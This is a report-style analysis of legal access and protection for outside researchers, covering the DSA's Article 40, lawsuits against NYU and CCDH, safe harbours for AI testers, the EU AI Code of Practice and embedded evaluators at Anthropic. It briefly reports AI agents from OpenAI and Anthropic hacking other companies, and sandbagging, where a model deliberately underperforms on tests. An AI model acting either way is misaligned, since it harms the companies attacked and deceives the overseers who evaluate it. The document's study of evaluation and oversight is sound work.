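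The main weakness of Article 40(12) is that researchers apply to the platform itself. AlgorithmWatch (2025) warns them to expect an online form, some weeks of waiting and follow-up questions. Findings from March 2026 by the DSA40 Collaboratory, a project that tracks such applications, show that X rejected about three-quarters of them, while TikTok approved about three-quarters (Bruns, 2026, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms via the DSA40 Collaboratory*).

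These rates may be skewed because the tracker relies partly on researchers reporting their own results, and people may send different kinds of request to each platform. But the Collaboratory also found that some platforms rejected applications on grounds the DSA does not allow, or asked for more information than it requires. A high approval rate is also little evidence of good data, since TikTok's API omitted many public videos.

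Researchers have also tried to use the right collectively. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the Collaboratory asked six platforms to send regular lists of their most-viewed content in each EU country to more than 20 research organisations. If the platforms agreed, the public could again have something like the daily list of popular Facebook posts that CrowdTangle once made possible, but based on views.

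### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and in July 2024 reached the preliminary view that X was discouraging researchers or leaving them no choice but to pay disproportionately high fees for its API. That view is the clearest sign so far that a price can itself breach Article 40(12), although the article does not mention fees.

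In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Mason Hayes & Curran, a law firm, gives three grounds for the fine: X's failure to give researchers access to public data, its paid blue checkmarks, and its database of advertisements. The failure to give researchers access accounted for €40 million. The Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public posts, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

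In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reported. The plan covers researchers' access to data, and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out. So researchers may have to wait until January 2027 for the full changes, just over three years after the Commission opened the case. X is also challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has announced it will join the challenge.

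In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had both made it burdensome to request public data and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides. TikTok responded that loosening its safeguards would make the DSA conflict with EU privacy law. Privacy law does make some data difficult to share, but it can't explain why TikTok's API returned wrong view counts for public videos.

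When the Commission summarised its enforcement on researcher access in May 2026, it mentioned only one fine, against X. It had also accepted binding commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress. Commitments may get researchers data sooner than a contested fine, but they leave the legal limits less clear for everyone else.

### Researchers who went to court in Germany

In February 2025, Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit, went to court without waiting for the European Commission to act. It asked a Berlin court to make X provide public data before the German election on 23 February. The court issued an urgent order within days, but X contested it, and the election passed before the court ruled on X's objections. In May the court decided against DRI because DRI had waited too long to claim that the matter was urgent. But it accepted that researchers could bring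 such claims in German courts rather than having to sue in Ireland, where X has its EU headquarters.

DRI sued X again over data on Hungary's April 2026 election. That February, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to give it access.

These cases suggest that a court can act much faster than the Commission, at least when a researcher has a fixed deadline and applies early. They are less useful to a researcher without a lawyer. The Society for Civil Rights, a German group that specialises in strategic lawsuits, supported DRI. Courts elsewhere may not follow the German ones. Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet decided whether individuals can enforce the DSA against a platform.

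### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

American researchers have had to rely on data they collect themselves, and platforms have objected to that too. The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why each one had reached them. Facebook's public archive did not include this targeting information.

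In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they stop. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. This also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and the advertising archive, and more than two dozen other researchers and journalists stopped receiving data through the project.

Facebook justified the suspension by citing its terms of service, which prohibited automated data collection. It argued that the extension gathered data about people who had not consented, and that an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required Facebook to protect users' privacy. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose advertisements were already public. Mozilla had examined the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts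 or information about their friends. Two days after the suspension, the FTC told Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

The FTC's letter removed Facebook's best justification but did not restore the accounts. No court considered whether Facebook's terms could lawfully forbid the extension, because Facebook could stop the work without suing anyone. An AI company could likewise stop an evaluator's work by closing the account they use to test its models, without going to court.

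### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, in a federal court in California and demanded tens of millions of dollars. CCDH had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform, and X blamed the reports for driving away advertisers.

The contract claim concerned CCDH's use of an automated tool to scrape posts, which X's terms did not allow. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the claim in March 2024 because X sought compensation for advertisers' reaction to what CCDH had published, not for harm done by the scraping itself, such as slower servers. He concluded that the case was about punishing CCDH for its speech, and struck out the claim under a California law against lawsuits that aim to silence public criticism.

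X also brought a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer misuse. CCDH had used another organisation's login to search X data held by Brandwatch, a company that sells social media analysis. The law allows private lawsuits only over certain losses, mainly those connected with damage to computers or data, and Breyer ruled that X had not shown any. He also dismissed two claims that CCDH had induced others to break their contracts or interfered with those contracts.

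X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if the ruling stands, its protection is narrow. Breyer did not decide that researchers may ignore a platform's terms, and a platform that sued only for the measurable cost of scraping would have a stronger case. The California law lets a defendant who wins recover legal fees, but many states have weaker versions or none.

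In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because no password protected them. But a lower court later found that hiQ Labs, the company scraping the profiles, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In the western states at least, a researcher who collects public data is therefore more at risk from a contract claim than from a computer misuse claim. AI models generally require an account, so their users have already agreed to the developer's terms.

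Even a lawsuit that fails may deter researchers. CCDH defended itself for eight months before the dismissal and then faced an appeal. A doctoral student would be unlikely to take that risk for a thesis. Many respondents to the 2023 survey of Twitter researchers worried about legal action.

### The Knight Institute's safe harbour

In 2018, before either dispute, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to add a safe harbour to its terms for journalists and researchers who study the platform in the public interest. Facebook did not agree.

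In 2022 the institute proposed a law instead. It would protect people from civil claims and criminal liability when they collect platform data by scraping, from data donated by users or with accounts created for research. To qualify, their project would have to aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and they would have to take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy, avoid misleading people with research accounts and avoid seriously burdening the platform's systems. US senators included a similar protection in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which they introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither bill passed.

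This approach avoids several of Article 40's problems. Journalists qualify, nobody has to wait for a regulator's approval, and a platform that supplies bad data can't stop researchers from collecting their own. The objection is that nobody checks the researchers' security until after they have the data. Cambridge Analytica's data also came from an academic's app, which is why the proposal depends heavily on its privacy conditions.

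A safe harbour would have protected CCDH's scraping, but it would not have revealed how X ranked posts, because it does not give researchers access to data they cannot already see. Protection from lawsuits alone would not have kept the NYU accounts open, so a safe harbour for researchers who need accounts also has to restrict suspensions.

### Article 40 as a model for AI access

Article 40 will soon apply to part of ChatGPT. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the obligations to begin in January 2027. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear how far the designation covers conversations that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess those conversations too, because the DSA covers systems related to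 a designated service.

Vetted researchers could ask OpenAI for data that no outsider can collect, such as how ChatGPT chooses its sources, or suitably protected records of how people use it during an election. Article 40(12) may be less useful for ChatGPT than for social platforms, because most of ChatGPT's answers are visible only to the person who asked. It is not clear that either right allows anyone to run new tests on the model, since both concern data that the company already has. Services that have not been designated are exempt from both (European Commission, 2025).

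Developers can reject researchers from their own access programmes without giving reasons. A law similar to Article 40 for testing models would solve this problem, because under Article 40 a regulator decides by published criteria and has to explain a refusal. Developers could still object, and would have more grounds than most platforms to cite trade secrets and security, especially if an evaluator wanted white-box access or a model without safeguards. The delegated act requires the company to substantiate the risk and the regulator to consider whether the conditions of access already reduce it, but few regulators have staff who could make that judgement about a frontier model.

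Eligibility would need more thought, because the DSA's conditions would probably admit many universities and specialist nonprofits but exclude commercial testing firms and most newspapers. They would admit a team from Kenya only if it studied risks in the EU. A rule based on what evaluators can do safely, rather than on the kind of organisation they belong to, would admit more people who can find faults.

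Delay would do more damage in AI evaluation than in social media research. A study of the 2024 Romanian election is still worthwhile in 2027 if the data survive. But if an approval procedure took its full eight months, the frontier, at its recent pace, would advance about eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index before an evaluator could run the first test. Approving evaluators in advance, instead of separately for each project and company, would avoid most of this delay. Advance approval would suit repeated tests of new models better than requests for personal data, because the regulator has to weigh each data request against the privacy of particular people.

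The gap in Article 40's rules on cost would also matter more for AI models, because every new test of a closed model costs money, while researchers can reuse a dataset at little extra expense. A law on access to AI models would therefore have to specify how much use it covers and at what price.

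## Legal protection and access rights for people who test models

People who test AI models have no right comparable to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a claim to data that a platform already holds. They depend on developers' promises, prosecutors' restraint and, in Europe, a voluntary code of practice that most leading Western developers have signed. The code calls for free access and protection from retaliation, but it does not specify how much access is enough.

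### How a test can break the rules

AI developers publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with a model. The terms of service make these policies binding, so breaking them is a breach of contract. Safety testers often have to break them, because they are looking for the outputs the policies forbid. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 versions of a request for help making a nerve agent, to test whether it will comply. The developer may suspend the account without knowing why the evaluator sent the requests, which would also end every other study that used the account.

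Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

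A developer could also sue for breach of contract, as X did over scraping. Two US statutes add to the risk. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a developer could argue that using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) exceeds the user's authorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and a developer might claim that its safeguards are such a lock. It is unclear how well either argument would work against someone who only typed prompts.

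Testers are more likely to be suspended than sued. The closest the paper comes to an example of an AI company suing a tester is a case in which OpenAI was the defendant. OpenAI tried to have the New York Times' copyright suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

There is little evidence of how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal discussions with other researchers, and acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who had already given up. Much of the early work used Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and test without an account. But Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of a lawsuit over intellectual property.

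### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make a legal promise and a technical one. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any terms of service that forbid the tests. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

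The company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their policies. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company could not count on being protected, because the company could withdraw the protection.

A company can waive only its own claims, so prosecutors could still bring charges. Some tests, such as prompting an image model to produce child sexual abuse material, may be crimes no matter who runs them. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". That probably excludes some serious flaws in AI models, such as giving racist hiring advice. CyberScoop also reports doubt about whether the policy covers all AI research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre point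 out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

Under the technical promise, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts that researchers use in good faith. It would hear appeals against suspensions and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to limit research on the grounds that the results might be against its interests.

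In return, researchers would test only the systems that the company's rules cover. They would report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not be allowed to disrupt the service or harm its users, and if they came across private data they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the developer from deciding alone who counts as a researcher. In one, universities, public bodies or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them API keys. The University of Michigan already similarly helped vet researchers for Meta's data. Independent approval would spread the work of vetting, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still choose only a few friendly partners. Each partner would also be responsible for any misuse of its keys. After thieves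 used one stolen key to spend $600,000 of METR's credits, a cautious university might approve very few people.

The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards. The company would publish its criteria, reply to appeals within a fixed time and give reasons, ideally using outside reviewers. This requires less preparation, but a researcher who wins an appeal after a month may be too late to influence a release.

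### Whether it would shield misuse

The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people do, and that anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. They borrow this argument from the Knight Institute's proposal for social platforms. They also argue that the current terms can deter researchers, who risk losing their accounts, from investigating flaws that malicious users keep exploiting.

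This is a good answer for lawsuits, which happen after the event, when both sides can produce evidence. It is less convincing for suspensions, which a company may need to use while someone is still doing harm. Suppose a company's filters flag 1,000 accounts, and 20 belong to researchers. If the company spares everyone who claims to be doing research, and a tenth of the other 980 users make that claim, it leaves 98 harmful accounts open to protect 20 researchers.

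Advance registration would avoid most of this problem, because the company could exempt only registered accounts from suspension. It could also suspend everyone at once and hear researchers' appeals within days. Longpre and colleagues accept that a company may need to check researchers in advance, or at least after a disputed suspension.

How much vetting of testers is reasonable depends on the test. Someone who tests a public model for hiring bias can do little damage, so rules enforced afterwards are enough. A lawsuit is a poor remedy for a released pathogen or a cyberattack on a hospital, so developers have good reason to vet people before letting them test whether a model without safeguards could help cause such harm. Developers need not do this vetting alone.

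### The copyright petition and shared flaw reports

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, it considered a petition to let researchers get around technical protections to study bias and other problems in generative AI. It recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the recommendation.

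The Office concluded that the difficulties researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a developer from closing a researcher's account. But the Office did not settle whether a jailbreak can violate section 1201, so researchers were left without an exemption and without knowing whether they needed one. They can ask for an exemption again in the round due to end in 2027.

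*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, and company disclosure programmes that cover far more than security bugs and include a safe harbour. It also calls for a central body to pass reports on to every company affected, because a prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on other models too.

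A standard form would be especially useful for AI because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A report that says only that a model "gives bomb instructions" is hard to check. If it also includes the model version, the settings and how often the prompt worked, such as three of 100 attempts, the developer can repeat the test and see whether a fix has lowered the rate. The form would add little cost, but it would not help anyone who could not afford the 100 attempts.

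### What developers promise now

The 2024 survey by Longpre and colleagues covered seven companies and is now mainly useful as a baseline. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the limits were unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

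In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile so testers can see that they have joined. A company that has adopted only HackerOne's separate statement for traditional security research may not have protected AI safety tests. Testers should also check whether the company promises not to close their accounts.

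The largest developers have made a more specific commitment. In the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, they promise not to retaliate against certain outside evaluators. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

| Developer | Protection or procedure found in 2024 | Code's safety chapter |
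|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for security and some academic safety research; appeals | Signed |
| Anthropic | Safe harbour for security; company was sole judge of good faith | Signed |
| Google | Some reasons given for enforcement; no appeals process found | Signed |
| Meta | Safe harbour for security; company was sole judge of good faith | Not listed |
| Cohere | No appeals process found | Signed |
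| Inflection | Some reasons given for enforcement; appeals | Not listed |
| Midjourney | Appeals | Not listed |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Not surveyed | Signed |
| xAI | Not surveyed | Signed |

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list either. Outsiders can download many Chinese models and test them without permission, so a missing signature matters less for those models than for closed ones.

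American law has done less to give outsiders access to models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI required large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators had taken part in their risk assessments, but did not require them to give any evaluator access. Disclosure lets the public see when a developer used no outside evaluators, but it doesn't help an evaluator the developer has turned away.

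### Outside evaluation before release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety commitments apply only to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models. The drafters assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have such models. Developers of these models have to assess at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

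Before releasing such a model, a signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it as well as its own staff. The appendices, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, list what the outsiders should receive:

- adequate access to the model, which may include its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results
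- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most tests
- an adequate computing budget, including for long runs and repeats, and engineering support.

These terms are much better than those of the credit programmes, and better than some private arrangements. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released about two months after the Code, had less than a week. This did not necessarily breach the Code, which gives 20 days as an example rather than a minimum.

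The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. This protects secret test questions.

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two situations, one of which is when it can show that its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. This should exempt many cheaper models but few new frontier models.

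The other exemption applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer then only has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the exemption may be necessary. But a developer that offers unattractive terms is more likely to find nobody, and the exemption does not require it to improve its offer and try again.

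### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code applies once a model is on the market. A signatory must give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" what the measure calls "adequate free access" to three things:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, if available
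- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought if available.

This is close to what an evaluator needs to separate a model's abilities from the effects of its safeguards. An evaluator testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's current models would need more than the public Fable 5.2. If Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 in the EU, Mythos is probably the most capable version on the market for cyberattacks, so the evaluator should get access to it and to any version with even fewer safeguards. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's credit programme for safety researchers would satisfy this part of the Code by itself.

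Measure 3.5 gives outsiders no access to models that a developer uses only internally, because those models are not on the market. This gap has become more important since Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026.

Developers can provide access through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the model for download. They must publish suitable criteria for choosing among applicants, and can set stricter criteria for the version with fewer safeguards. The developer still chooses who gets access, and the Code does not require it to explain a rejection. The Code also gives rejected applicants no appeal to a regulator like those that decide applications under Article 40.

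Evaluators get less confidentiality after a model's release than before it. After release, a signatory may store and analyse evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it may not train models on their inputs or outputs without permission. Seeing the results lets a developer fix flaws quickly, but it also lets the developer follow a critical study before publication, which may discourage evaluators from using the free access for their most sensitive work.

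### The bar on retaliation

A signatory may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their tests or publications. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, use their access for seriously dangerous activities or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing flaws. The developer can use that procedure to delay publication by no more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is necessary for an exceptional reason, such as a material increase in risk from publication.

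These conditions resemble the duties in the safe-harbour proposal, but the Code protects fewer people. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect anyone who did good-faith research and followed the rules. The Code protects "the independent external evaluators", which in context appears to mean those the developer has accepted. A doctoral student who finds a flaw through an ordinary paid account could not safely rely on that protection.

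The Code also does not define retaliation. Suspending an evaluator's account because of a critical paper would surely count. It is less clear whether it would be retaliation to not select the same evaluator for the next model, and the evaluator would struggle to prove the motive. For an organisation that needs access to every new model, losing the next invitation could be as damaging as a suspension.

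### What "adequate" leaves open

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but has no entry for "adequate", the word that describes evaluators' access. The appendix on testing before release gives examples of adequate time and resources. Measure 3.5 gives no such examples for free access after release, and does not specify how many evaluators or tokens would be adequate.

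The amount of free access greatly affects what an evaluator can find. At HAL's average cost per rollout, an evaluator who used $1,000 of access and saw no harmful acts still could not rule out a rate of one in 180 rollouts. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about $55,000 of access. A developer could describe either amount as adequate, but an evaluator with the smaller one would miss many of the rare failures that matter most when millions of people use a model.

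It would help if the Code tied the amount of access to the question a test is meant to answer. For each risk, the developer and the regulator could agree on the failure rate a test must be able to detect, then calculate how many rollouts that requires. They would need to revise the budget as prices and models changed, but evaluators would no longer have to argue over what "adequate" means.

The rules on who qualifies are also unfinished. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A very strict reading could exclude anyone who relies on the free access the Code requires, which can hardly be the intention. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July on the independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have. If the final standard requires a long record of testing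 frontier models, it may favour the few organisations that already have access.

### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers enforce the AI Act, and developers can comply with the Act without signing the Code. A version of the Act that Longpre and colleagues cite required developers to describe their "internal and/or external adversarial testing", which does not make external testing compulsory. Meta or another developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that strong internal tests are enough. A signatory that refused access to external evaluators would have more to explain, because it relies on the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

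The Commission can also arrange its own tests of a model. Article 92 of the Act, reprinted by Better Regulation, allows this when the developer's information is insufficient or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. A regulation on how these evaluations are conducted came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

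*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) says the draft extended this access to a model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission could also order a developer to switch off logging that might track the evaluation. These powers would help to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test. METR warned in 2025 that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 could not reliably rule out sandbagging.

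The appointed experts would have much better access than most independent evaluators, but they would be answering the Commission's questions. Uuk objected that the draft did not require the Commission to publish any findings or set a minimum length for an evaluation. The draft also overlooked some ties between experts and the industry, such as research funding and donated computing power. Uuk wanted independent researchers to be able to submit evidence during enforcement proceedings, since the Act gives the formal right to complain to companies that build products on a developer's model.

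Enforcement will also depend on staff. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the EU to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay technical experts far more than usual. Without enough experts, the Commission would have to rely on developers' own judgment of whether evaluators had adequate access.

An evaluator who thinks that a signatory has offered too little access has no precedent to cite, because no publicly known case so far concerns a developer's refusal to give evaluators access. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a first test on a different issue, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers those incidents. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI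 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

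## Evaluators inside companies and the question of who pays

Access to a model, even free access, does not let outsiders see how a company trains it, uses it internally or decides that it is safe. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic began bringing evaluators into the company to examine these things. Nearly everything the public knows about the arrangements comes from Anthropic and its evaluators. Their statements are good evidence of the agreed terms, but both sides want the arrangements to look credible, and nobody has yet seen what happens when they seriously disagree.

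### METR's team at Anthropic

In September, Amodei called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. METR's team had started by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have desks and equipment at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams.

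METR has not accepted money from any AI company, including Anthropic, so donors pay for its staff. Developers supply much of its model use through "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering.

METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined sensitive categories, and it decides whether a passage falls into one. METR describes this right more broadly, as covering any non-public information in its November assessment, so the categories may not limit redactions much in practice. The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. That is true of METR's conclusions but not of its evidence. Three weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the evidence from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up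 Anthropic's research.

Anthropic had used its powers less under older, harsher terms. It could have vetoed or redacted any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. This was probably because there was less to hide, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal Risk Report, whereas the November team saw extensive private data. An unused veto can still affect a review if evaluators leave out what they expect the company to block. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic read the draft, but that doesn't establish whether they had held back while writing it.

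METR partly made up for the November redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more serious. Readers can reasonably accept a summary of evidence that points clearly one way, but some readers who saw this evidence might have reached a different conclusion from METR's.

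In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial concern is plausible, since rivals would value details of how a company had sped up its research. But White did not explain why the committee could not read the evidence in confidence.

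### What the access revealed

According to White's letter, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic broadly agrees.

The team also learned that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's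 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two, which an outsider with an API account could not have discovered.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Within weeks of announcing the arrangement, Anthropic had let METR publish a view the company had reason to dislike.

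### Accenture's contract

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. These sums are planned investments, not firm commitments, and they are separate from Accenture's fee.

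Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says neither exists yet. Companies rarely criticise their own arrangements in this way, and the criticism is fair. But Anthropic could have given its share to a third party with the power to hire, pay and replace the evaluators, without waiting for an industry fund. That body would still have known where its money came from, but Accenture could not have lost the work simply by annoying Anthropic.

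Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude's success. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore cannot meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded organisations have no other significant business with frontier developers. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) adds that Accenture had made a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier. Having two such partners makes Accenture less dependent on either, but it still earns more when businesses adopt AI.

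Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one evaluation contract, though Faculty may rely on the work much more. Accenture helps many businesses and governments use AI, so it may notice practical dangers that a research nonprofit would miss, and it can hire far more people than METR can.

### OpenAI and the other developers

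OpenAI has let evaluators in for shorter periods. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing similar work at Anthropic earlier that year. OpenAI also let METR's investigators spend six days on its premises after the hack of Hugging Face. Each visit had a fixed subject and an end date. An embedded team can return to a problem months later to see whether the company fixed it, and can notice things that nobody asked it to investigate.

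Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought, in a pilot assessment at the start of 2026 for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to run periodically instead of waiting for a product release, so it can cover models that a developer uses for months without selling them.

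Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, it does not require giving them employee-like access. A company could presumably keep the pledge by hiring someone to run a short test on a finished model.

### METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. It appeared a month before Anthropic announced that METR's team had started. SE Gyges regards social ties as the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw,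 and SE Gyges thinks METR would fail such a test.

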